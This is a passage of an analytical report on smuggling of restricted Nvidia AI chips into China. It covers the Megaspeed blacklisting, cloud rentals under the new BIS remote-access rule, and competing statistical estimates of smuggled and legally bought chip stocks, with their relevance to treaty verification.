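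On 23 November 2026, 26 months after the inspection in Malaysia, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them American technology, which BIS will normally refuse. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which is much weaker than the claim that Megaspeed diverted 50,000 chips. The Justice Department is running a criminal investigation but had announced no charges when the listing took effect.

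One of the six companies is Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary that had financed Megaspeed's Malaysian business. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that the listing lacks the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods that contain US technology. But BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made (Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*).

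Politics probably accounts for part of the delay. The Commerce Department had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025, and the administration had held off listing more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. So a company's absence from the list in 2026 is weak evidence that officials trusted it.

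The listing makes it harder for Megaspeed to get spare parts and new chips, but it does not help find the missing ones, which have also become harder to trace. Tom's Hardware reported that by April 2026 Bridge Data Centres, a landlord owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, had removed Megaspeed as a tenant. Any servers that Megaspeed owned there had to be moved, so their locations in a 2025 count are out of date.

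### A rack in Shanghai

In late November 2026 Bloomberg found documents placing Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. A company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips that weighs more than 1,500 kilograms, as security for a bank loan. The lender's filing gave the serial number. Bloomberg looked it up in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports. (Alice Huang is a former Megaspeed executive.) Gigabyte later matched the serial numbers to equipment it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to Astera's *Gigabyte выяснила происхождение обнаруженных в Китае серверов Nvidia*. Gigabyte could not explain how the hardware got from that customer to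 China.

Shanghai Shuoyao has confirmed that it supplies services to Megaspeed, and Megaspeed showed investors a rendering of the same Shanghai project in 2024. But Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed moved the rack, according to LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026). Measured by TPP, the rack also equals only about 245 H100e, or 0.2 per cent of the gap at Megaspeed.

While investigators in the smuggling prosecutions worked forward from American sellers, journalists in this case traced a rack in China back to its manufacturer within days, because a borrower had written down a serial number. A government running a covert project would not use its servers as collateral, so treaty inspectors shouldn't count on mistakes of this kind. But if they found an undeclared server, the manufacturer's record would identify its first buyer.

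According to another filing, a leasing firm wholly owned by a Shanghai government agency lent 90 million yuan to a second company at the site, and the loan documents described a server with Blackwell chips. A public body had therefore seen documents placing restricted hardware in the city. This falls far short of showing a state programme, but it is better evidence of official knowledge than most of the court cases offer.

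### Chinese-owned buyers in the United States

A buyer registered in the US can also have Chinese owners. A CBS News investigation from November 2026, *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, describes two such firms. One of them, RiCloud AI, is a data centre company in San Jose that belongs to a group headquartered in Shenzhen. RiCloud became an official Nvidia partner ten weeks after it was incorporated. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 servers with B300 chips, for $120 million, to a Taiwanese company that had mainly sold whisky and earned $609,000 the year before. The US government has not accused RiCloud or its parent of anything. Many small companies are rushing into AI, so an odd customer is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

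The other firm, Aivres, builds servers. It was called Inspur but changed its name after the United States blacklisted companies in the Chinese Inspur group in March 2023. Aivres is not on the blacklist. According to a New York Times analysis of trade records cited by CBS News, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion worth of computers with Blackwell chips. The buyers were Megaspeed and another cloud company in Malaysia, Aolani.

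Nvidia's sales figures show how easily records can obscure a buyer's nationality. Until November 2025, the company broke down its sales by billing address. When it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters, it attributed an additional $7.9 billion of its 2024 sales to Chinese firms. Even so, according to CBS News, Nvidia's filings class sales to RiCloud AI as American. A chip registry that recorded only the buyer's country would have the same problem, so it would also need to record the buyer's ultimate parent company.

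Chips that a Chinese-owned firm keeps in California are poorly suited to a hidden stockpile, because an American court can order their seizure. They become more useful once the firm sells or leases them abroad.

### How much computing Chinese firms rent

The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* traced one rental in 2025. Indosat, an Indonesian telecom company, bought 32 racks from Aivres for about $100 million after finding a customer, a Shanghai start-up called INF Tech. The racks hold about 2,300 Blackwell chips and are in a data centre in Jakarta. The newspaper found no evidence that the deal broke American law. It had earlier reported that some Chinese customers of foreign data centres carry their data back and forth on hard drives in suitcases.

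Some deals are much larger. In December 2025 the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is more than 30,000 H100e. Carnegie also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

Nobody has a good figure for how much computing Chinese firms rent from the cloud. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper end would be correct only if Chinese firms rented everything on the market. To estimate that supply, King starts with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't rent out computing, which leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the capacity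 that leading American AI developers use leaves about 11 million, and a closer look at Nvidia's smaller customers lowers the figure to 9 million. The lower end adds up the deals that journalists and companies have reported, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it. Analysts at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, used a simulation to estimate about 1 million H100e.

How much this adds to China's own computing depends on how much China already has. King reckons that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise the total by over 60 per cent, which implies that China has a little over 1 million H100e of its own. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million from the demand side, in which case 670,000 rented H100e would add less than a quarter. The rented capacity is at least six times the gap at Megaspeed.

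### Why renting was legal, or seemed to be

American export law controls goods, software and technology. BIS had long advised that a company that only provides computing capacity isn't exporting anything, because it ships nothing to the user (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The 2023 licence requirement covered chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it didn't expressly mention rented time. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies was a red flag, in case the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). The warning did not cover ordinary commercial rentals. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over such services, but Congress had not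 passed it.

BIS now says that part of this was always illegal. In the preamble to its November 2026 rule, it maintains that "for an entity" always covered chips for a data centre where a Chinese company was the buyer or used more than half of the computing remotely. Holland & Knight notes that BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. On that reading, the Jakarta deal might have needed a licence if INF Tech took more than half the capacity. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is sarcastic about the claim, and the industry had clearly understood the law differently.

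### The limit of 12 million TPP

The new rule requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies from China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H100s, or roughly 95 servers of eight. With newer hardware, 334 B200s or four GB300 racks are enough to exceed it.

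Earlier deals far exceeded this limit. The Jakarta racks total about 83 million TPP, seven times the limit, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s total 540 million, 45 times the limit. To keep renting even 670,000 H100e without licences, Chinese firms would have to spread their work over nearly 900 separate data centres.

A provider can't get under the limit by splitting a cluster between two sites. The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share computing resources or workloads as one system, even if the link is only digital. Law firms describe the threshold slightly differently. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing provided to "a" company from a restricted country, while WilmerHale's summary refers to the access that such companies receive at the site. If the second reading is right, ten Chinese customers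 with 100 H100s each would together put a data centre over the limit, even though each is far below it alone.

Enforcement depends on checks by the sellers. A supplier must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. The rule also covers customers elsewhere who train models for a Chinese company. If a data centre turns its chips over to a restricted customer after delivery, that also requires BIS's permission, according to National Law Review.

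Data centres that already provided such computing have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition these licences would lift, and doubts that BIS has the authority to impose the whole rule without a new law. A court could strike down part of it.

It also leaves several ways to rent. Chips inside the United States have not been exported, so it does not cover a Chinese company that rents from a data centre in Virginia. Systems that only recommend products or content to users are exempt if the supplier reports them, but a cluster that ranks videos could also be used to train other models unless somebody checks. Companies from countries not under an American arms embargo face no limit, so the rule would not hinder most other states that might want to run a covert project.

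### Rented chips and removed chips in a covert project

Once a state has moved servers from a foreign data centre to one of its military bases, neither the data centre's owner nor a foreign court can switch off the chips, unless the manufacturer has built in a way to do so. If all 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips reached one owner, they would be enough for a large training cluster. There is no evidence that they did, and smugglers usually sell to many customers.

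The missing chips also leave a gap in someone's accounts. In the Megaspeed case, anyone with the customs data and Nvidia's catalogue could use subtraction to find how many chips were unaccounted for. But the gap is in the accounts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so another government that had acquired the chips years earlier could deny knowing about them. The denial would be hard to disprove unless an inspector found one of the chips on that government's territory.

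Rented chips are poorly suited to secret work that has to last for years. The host has the contract, the payment records and a log of how many chips the customer used and when, and under the new rule its suppliers should have copies of its customer checks. The host can also end the service within hours. A government could rent through a start-up or a foreign shell company, and the host may not be able to tell what kind of model its customer is training. But the government would have to keep up the disguise for the whole project, in a country whose authorities could demand the records at any time.

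Rented chips could still be valuable before an agreement starts. A state could legally rent tens of thousands of chips, train models on them, and bring home the trained models and the lessons from failed experiments. Cutting off the service afterwards would not undo this, and a count of chips would not reveal it. INF Tech's 2,300 chips are too few to develop a leading model, but Tencent's 15,000 could do substantial work.

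Renting also makes it easier for a country to hold chips back at home. If its companies do their ordinary commercial work on rented machines in Japan or Malaysia, its government can put domestic chips into storage without causing a shortage that customers would notice. The host country's declaration would give the correct number and location of the rented chips, while the hidden chips would still be in the country whose companies are renting.

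## Statistical estimates of the number of chips smuggled

Court files and the gap at Megaspeed quantify only the schemes that were detected. To estimate the total, an analyst has to guess how much smuggling went undetected, and that guess affects the estimate more than anything in the files. Three groups have published estimates for China. Their middle figures are within a factor of two of one another, but the groups used each other's inputs, so the agreement is weaker evidence that the figures are accurate.

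### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. It starts from twelve alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and press investigations, and leaves out attempts that clearly failed. The twelve cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

Two of the twelve cases make up about 90% of the total. Company-1, the pass-through buyer in the Super Micro case, accounts for about 141,000 H100e, and Megaspeed for about 111,000. The other ten add up to roughly 30,000, and the smallest involved a college student with six A100s.

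The entry for Company-1 is generous because it converts all $2.5 billion of the company's purchases into chips, although prosecutors specified only $510 million of deliveries to China. Epoch AI corrects for this in the next step by assuming that servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion reached China, because the indictment alleges that most of them did. It also allows Megaspeed's contribution to range from zero to 50,000 chips. It then applies a general discount for false or overstated accusations, which keeps about 80 per cent of the documented quantity, with a plausible range of 61 to 94 per cent.

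The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggled chips that appears in a public case or report:

total smuggled = (documented quantity × share that really reached China) ÷ detection rate

For example, the middle values of the ranges are about 106,000 H100e for Company-1, 55,000 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for the other cases, which add up to 191,000. Keeping 80 per cent of that leaves 153,000. If a quarter of all smuggling is discovered, the total number smuggled is about 610,000 H100e.

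Epoch AI instead uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a range of possible answers. The median is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. This median is a little below the hand calculation, probably because the simulation discounts some cases more heavily than their midpoints would.

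Keeping the 153,000 fixed and changing only the detection rate gives very different totals:

| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) | Part that nobody has documented (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 1,377,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 | 459,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 102,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 | 38,000 |

Raising the assumed detection rate from 10 to 80 per cent reduces the estimated number of smuggled chips to one-eighth. At 10 per cent, there is no direct evidence for nine-tenths of the estimated chips.

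### Where the detection rate comes from

The median detection rate of 25 per cent is based on analogy with other crimes. Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It considers these crimes more similar to chip smuggling than drug trafficking is, because chip smugglers also have to deceive people with paperwork. It also argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender once can expose years of earlier shipments. The Super Micro case fits this argument well. But tax authorities can audit any taxpayer, while American investigators have no similar power over data centres in China. The true rate for chips could easily be half or double the rate for tax evasion.

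It is also unclear which detection range the model used. The main text of the estimate gives 10 to 80 per cent, while a note gives 10 to 60 per cent with a median of 24.5 per cent. That median fits the note's range if the model uses a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities like this. The median is then the square root of the product of the two ends, which is 24.5 per cent for 10 and 60 but 28 per cent for 10 and 80. However, the highest result in the published interval is about nine times the lowest, and a detection range of 10 to 60 per cent accounts for only a factor of six. Doubts about the individual cases could explain the rest, so the note is probably right, but the written account isn't enough to confirm it. The difference matters only at the low end of the estimate, where using 60 instead of 80 per cent raises the total by a third.

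A bigger problem is that the formula applies the same detection rate to every kind of smuggling. At 25 per cent, the undocumented part is 459,000 H100e, equivalent to more than four further operations the size of Company-1 that no prosecutor or journalist has found. That is possible, but large schemes are probably easier to notice than small ones. If 80 per cent of the volume in large schemes is detected, but only 10 per cent in small ones, the same discounted cases imply about 160,000 H100e from large schemes and 240,000 from small ones, or 400,000 in total. If instead the largest buyers are the best at hiding, the total would be well above a million.

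The rate also rises with time, because charges come long after the shipments. The Lui case, for example, became public too late for Epoch AI's April 2026 list. Dividing the number of 2025 cases by a rate based on crimes that have been investigated for years will therefore tend to underestimate that year's total.

The detection rate measures how often smuggling ends up in an indictment or a newspaper, not what share of a hidden stock inspectors would find under an international agreement. Even if the detection rate for smuggling were 25 per cent, inspectors with access to sites and manufacturers' records might find much more than a quarter of a hidden stock, or less if the government had prepared for them.

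### Counting sellers in China

The second half of the calculation estimates the same quantity from the demand side. Buyers in China usually get smuggled chips from dealers, who can advertise and talk to reporters because selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal there.

In July 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted Nvidia chips online and reached 25 of them directly. Many received dozens of chips each month. The following month, The New York Times counted nearly 100 such stores and spoke to 11. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

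*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports a search of three Chinese online marketplaces. Grunewald and Fist found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Multiplying these averages by the number of listings gives roughly 100,000 chips on offer in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that this total is shaky. Only some sellers stated a quantity, some listings were probably fake, and one dealer could run several storefronts. The total could also be too low, because large deals probably never appear on such sites.

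The evidence for 2025 involves more money and fewer sellers. The Financial Times reported that July that Chinese distributors from Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces had sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in three months, after the United States stopped sales of the H20. One dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million of these sales. The report, reproduced in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, bases the $1 billion figure on sales contracts and people with knowledge of the deals. Epoch AI converts that figure into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, assuming that just over half were B200s.

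To estimate a national total from these reports, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the chips each one sells, then scales the result up to include chips that don't pass through vendors. It assumes 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, when fewer press counts were available. In the model, a typical vendor sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year, but for the months of the H20 ban Epoch AI allows for a few selling at an annual rate of up to 40,000. The model also assumes that vendors handle about 82 per cent of all smuggled chips, with a range of 57 to 96 per cent.

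Multiplying uncertain factors compounds their uncertainty, and the volume per vendor is uncertain by a factor of nearly 60. The range of totals also depends on how the model samples that volume. Drawing a single average for all vendors makes the range implausibly wide, while drawing each vendor separately makes it too narrow because high and low sellers cancel out. Epoch AI compromises by drawing a separate volume for each vendor and applying a shared random adjustment, up or down, to the whole market. The resulting estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

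This method would not work if a state were buying in secret. It relies on traders advertising openly, which they do because dozens of them compete for customers and have no reason to hide from Chinese police. A ministry that ordered servers through a single trusted company would not generate any advertisements. The 18 per cent allowance for chips outside the dealer market is a guess about commercial firms, so it does not account for such orders.

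### Combining the two halves

Epoch AI combines the two results into its main estimate, a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

The low end of the blended estimate, 290,000, is higher than the low end of either estimate that goes into it (180,000 and 230,000). The simulation draws one random total from the case method and one from the dealer method, then averages them with more weight on the case method. The average is low only if both draws are low, which seldom happens if the draws are independent. Epoch AI points out that averaging also raises the median, because both distributions have a long tail of very large values.

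The two methods' errors are partly related, whereas this kind of averaging suits measurements with unrelated errors. Five of the twelve cases count as evidence for both methods. Some of the $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times traced through dealers may also have come from Company-1, since Gate of the Era dealt in Supermicro servers during the same weeks that Company-1 was allegedly shipping them to China. A more cautious approach would be to pick one method at random in each run and use its estimate. By a rough calculation, this leaves the median near 600,000 H100e and gives an interval from about 200,000 to nearly 2 million, with the lower bound almost a third below that from averaging.

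### How independent the three estimates are

Grunewald and Fist estimated in June 2025 that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90 per cent interval from just under 20,000 to nearly 800,000. Their main scenario, which involves small shell companies, assumes that 38 to 150 vendors each sell 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The vendor range allows for the true number to be about half or double The Wall Street Journal's figure of 70. The geometric means of the two ranges are about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month, which give a total of about 118,000 chips for the year.

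A second scenario, in which between one and ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and pass on 40 to 99 per cent of them, raises the estimate. Grunewald and Fist gave a 20 per cent chance that smugglers used both methods in 2024 and a 75 per cent chance that they used only the shell companies. The remaining 5 per cent covers the possibility that the framework is wrong. Later reports about Megaspeed closely resemble the second scenario, so 20 per cent may have been too low, at least for 2025. On the other hand, Grunewald and Fist warn that their method focuses on how smuggling could succeed and so probably understates the difficulties.

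ChinaTalk added 312,000 H100e, from its own simulation for 2025, to the 140,000 chips, for a total of 452,000 H100e. This counts each of the 140,000 chips as one H100e, although about a third of them were A100s in the original model. Epoch AI converts the same estimate to only 103,000 H100e. The ends of ChinaTalk's stated interval, 193,500 and 1,345,000, are the sums of the two years' low ends and high ends. Adding them this way is correct only if a low year always goes with another low year, so ChinaTalk's interval is probably too wide, while Epoch AI's is probably too narrow.

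| Estimate | Period | Chips (median) | H100e (median) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| ChinaTalk, including 2024 | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1.3 million |
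| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The estimates agree more closely on the number of chips than on computing power, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent models, with Blackwells making up about half of the 2025 total.

All three estimates depend on the same few newspaper investigations. The half of Epoch AI's model that covers dealers reuses the CNAS ranges for vendors and sales, and ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024. For 2025, both ChinaTalk and Epoch AI use the Financial Times report and the Super Micro indictment. If many of the 70 sellers counted by The Wall Street Journal had nothing to sell, all three totals would be too high.

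The indictment also shows how sensitive these models are to a single case. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 H100e before the news broke. Adding the case raised the median by 30 per cent, an increase that came from new evidence rather than further smuggling.

### The trade gap with Malaysia

Customs data offer a check that doesn't depend on dealers or informants. Every cross-border sale should appear in both the exporting and the importing country's records. Economists call these paired records mirror statistics and look for mismatches between them, which can be signs of smuggling, tax evasion or bad bookkeeping.

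According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a trader who needs to hide a re-export from Malaysian officials and the American supplier has much less reason to lie to Chinese customs.

Some of the usual errors in mirror statistics are far too small to explain the $3.2 billion gap. Import values normally include freight and insurance, while export values leave them out, but this typically adds only a few per cent. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January are counted in different years, but this mostly evens out over two years.

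A more serious problem is that customs services commonly record an import as coming from the country that made the goods, and an export as going to the last destination the exporter knows about. If a factory in Malaysia assembles a server with no restricted chips and sells it to a distributor in Singapore, who resells it to a buyer in Shenzhen, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia. Enough lawful trade of this kind could produce the whole gap. The same convention could also hide smuggling, because a server built in Taiwan that passes through Kuala Lumpur should appear in China's records as an import from Taiwan.

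False customs descriptions can also distort the estimate. Il Giornale's *Nvidia, trovati in Cina i chip esportati illegalmente*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting on the Shanghai data centre, describes Blackwell racks flown from Malaysia and listed as storage chassis in customs papers. If the Chinese import papers used the same label, neither country's trade data would count the racks as servers, and the gap would not include them.

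If all $3.2 billion were smuggled AI servers, it would buy about 91,000 H100s at the Lui case's price of $280,000 per server, or 57,000 B200s at an assumed $450,000. That is 90,000 to 140,000 H100e, or a seventh to about a fifth of Epoch AI's central estimate, which seems plausible for one route out of several. Epoch AI data cited in Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* put Malaysia's imports of Nvidia accelerators over the same two years at 275,000. Between a fifth and a third of those accelerators would then have gone on to China.

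But even Malaysia's imports are uncertain. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese trade figures of $4.9 billion for GPUs shipped to Malaysia in 2024 and $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025. Together, these come to more than $41,000 for each of the 275,000 accelerators, and they exclude the last eight months of 2025. The Taiwanese category probably includes equipment other than GPUs. Steep growth in imports isn't evidence of smuggling, since Malaysia was building data centres at the time, many of them for Chinese customers who rent the chips.

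Searching for individual shipments finds much less. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade records for named Nvidia chips shipped through Southeast Asia and India. It found $13.4 million worth between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The Malaysian gap is about 240 times as large, but it doesn't identify individual servers. Some of the valuable shipments C4ADS found had no recorded weight or freight cost, and some had suspiciously round values. C4ADS (2026) says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

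If the Chinese government were hiding chips in violation of a treaty, it could close this gap by telling its customs officers not to record the imports. Both countries' records would then agree, and only a count of the chips installed in Malaysia would reveal the difference.

### Larger claims, and what happened in 2026

Several claims made in 2026 are much higher than the earlier estimates. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, believes more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, excluding chips such as the H20 and H800. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that the firm says the US Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion. The figure comes from the firm's own model of where chips are made and where they go, so it may be largely independent of smuggling cases reported in the press. However, SemiAnalysis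 hasn't published the number of chips or the mix of chip types.

Converting SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts into chips is guesswork. Tom's Hardware divides it by each chip's own power rating and gets 1.5 million B200s (3.8 million H100e) or 2.1 million H200s (2.1 million H100e). But if the figure refers to the power of whole servers, at 10 kilowatts for eight H100s, it equals 1.2 million chips, which is within Epoch AI's interval. SemiAnalysis published its figure in November 2026, so it may also include most of another year's smuggling.

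That same month, the technology news site The Information alleged that a network of companies had moved about 240,000 chips worth at least $7.5 billion into China. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* notes that Reuters could not verify this. The report links Megaspeed to the network, but most of the chips can't be the ones missing from Megaspeed's data centres, because the missing chips are mainly Blackwells and the allegation concerns H100s, H200s and some A100s.

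If the allegation is true, it nearly doubles the documented quantity. If the detection rate is kept at 25 per cent, the estimated total also nearly doubles. But the discovery could equally mean that the detection rate is higher than assumed, in which case the old total might be about right. The formula provides no way to tell whether the total or the detection rate should be raised.

Fernholz also credits Epoch AI with an estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes to hide their destination. This is more than four times the median of 466,000 in the April 2026 estimate and above that estimate's upper limit of about 1.1 million. The two million figure may refer to a different category of chips, and it shouldn't replace the earlier estimate without a published method.

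Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that for 2026, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, assumed China would smuggle in 4 per cent of the chips that American manufacturers planned to produce, or 276,000. If they were all Blackwells, that would be about 690,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all earlier years combined. The assumption isn't an independent forecast, because Tim Fist, the institute's director of emerging technology policy, co-wrote the CNAS estimate.

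Nobody has published an estimate of how many chips were smuggled in 2026. Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers in June and 30 in October, all at Kuala Lumpur's airport. At eight chips per server, the two seizures come to about 800 chips, or 0.3 per cent of the institute's figure. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that officials linked one network to at least five seizures worth over $25 million. These figures cover only intercepted shipments, and would be the same whether the rest of the trade had stopped or was going through another airport.

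Black-market prices are also an ambiguous indicator of how many chips are smuggled. Expansión, citing the Financial Times, reported in July 2026 that black-market prices for the chips had doubled within months. Tighter enforcement could have caused this by reducing supply, but so could growing demand, with no change in smuggling.

Epoch AI suggested that smuggling might fall in 2026 because prosecutors had broken up several large operations and legal sales might resume. But legal sales hardly resumed. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) reports that American conditions made H200 shipments difficult to approve and that Beijing was reluctant to buy them. Chinese companies that wanted Nvidia's best hardware therefore had much the same incentive to smuggle as in 2025.

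### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia has consistently disputed the scale of smuggling. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* quotes the company's 2025 statement that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls* reports that Nvidia told The Information it had seen no evidence of smuggling and called such claims "far-fetched".

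Nvidia has better arguments than a flat denial. It refuses to service smuggled hardware and withholds software updates, and Jacobs, in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, reports the company's view that backdoor shipments are often short-lived as a result. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, also said that the newest racks were too bulky to smuggle.

Few smuggled chips have been located in China. When a security firm found 32 B300s running in China Telecom's network in 2026, Nvidia disputed the significance of the find, pointing to the tens of millions of its GPUs operating in approved countries (IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips*). A sceptic could add that two cases account for nine-tenths of the documented H100e, that one of them may not involve smuggling, and that most of Epoch AI's total comes from dividing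 by a figure taken from tax evasion.

These objections weaken the high estimates more than the low ones. Racks with 72 Blackwell chips did reach Shanghai, so their size didn't prevent smuggling. The lack of support makes smuggled chips less useful, but buyers kept paying well above list price for them, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how easily other engineers can do the repairs. Comparing 32 chips with tens of millions also proves little, because the security firm found those 32 through a monitoring tool that somebody had left open to the internet without a password. Better-run data centres wouldn't show up that way. Even 466,000 smuggled chips would be only a few per cent of tens of millions.

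Even assumptions that strongly favour a low estimate leave a substantial number of smuggled chips. Suppose that Megaspeed diverted nothing, that Company-1 sent China only the $510 million worth of servers for which prosecutors give a figure, that a fifth of the remaining total is false or exaggerated, and that 80 per cent of all smuggling has already been detected. The formula then gives about 59,000 H100e, a fifth of Epoch AI's lower limit. With a detection rate of 25 per cent, the same evidence gives about 190,000.

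## Stockpiles from legal imports and domestic production

A state can also build an undeclared stock from chips it buys legally, sometimes ahead of an expected restriction, or makes in its own factories. China has bought and made chips on a large scale, mostly openly. No published evidence shows that it has set any aside to deceive inspectors, so the quantities indicate how much a government in its position could draw on, not how much China has hidden.

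### Legal purchases before the H200

ChinaTalk, working mostly from Epoch AI's data, estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 460,000 H100e of American AI chips before H200 sales began.

| Chip | Main period of legal sales to China | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
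| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | Late 2023 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | Late 2023 to April 2025 | 32,500 | 21,500 |

Chinese buyers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US government began to require a licence, spending almost $18 billion at an assumed price of $12,000 each. For work limited by memory speed, such as generating text for many users at once, these chips can do at least as much as the same number of H100s, so their H100e figure greatly understates their capacity for such work.

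Analysts know these totals better than any other part of China's stock, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts and designed most of the chips only for China. The 90 per cent interval runs from 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. In Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips, the upper end is more than five times the lower end. Most of the uncertainty concerns the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide. Analysts can't tell from the sellers' accounts whether buyers installed the chips or stored them.

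### Licences for the H200, and what arrived

After President Trump allowed H200 sales in December 2025, companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). These figures run to May 2026 and cover the H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. An H200 counts as one H100e and an MI325X as about 1.3, so the approvals total at least 880,000 H100e, nearly twice what China had legally bought in all earlier years.

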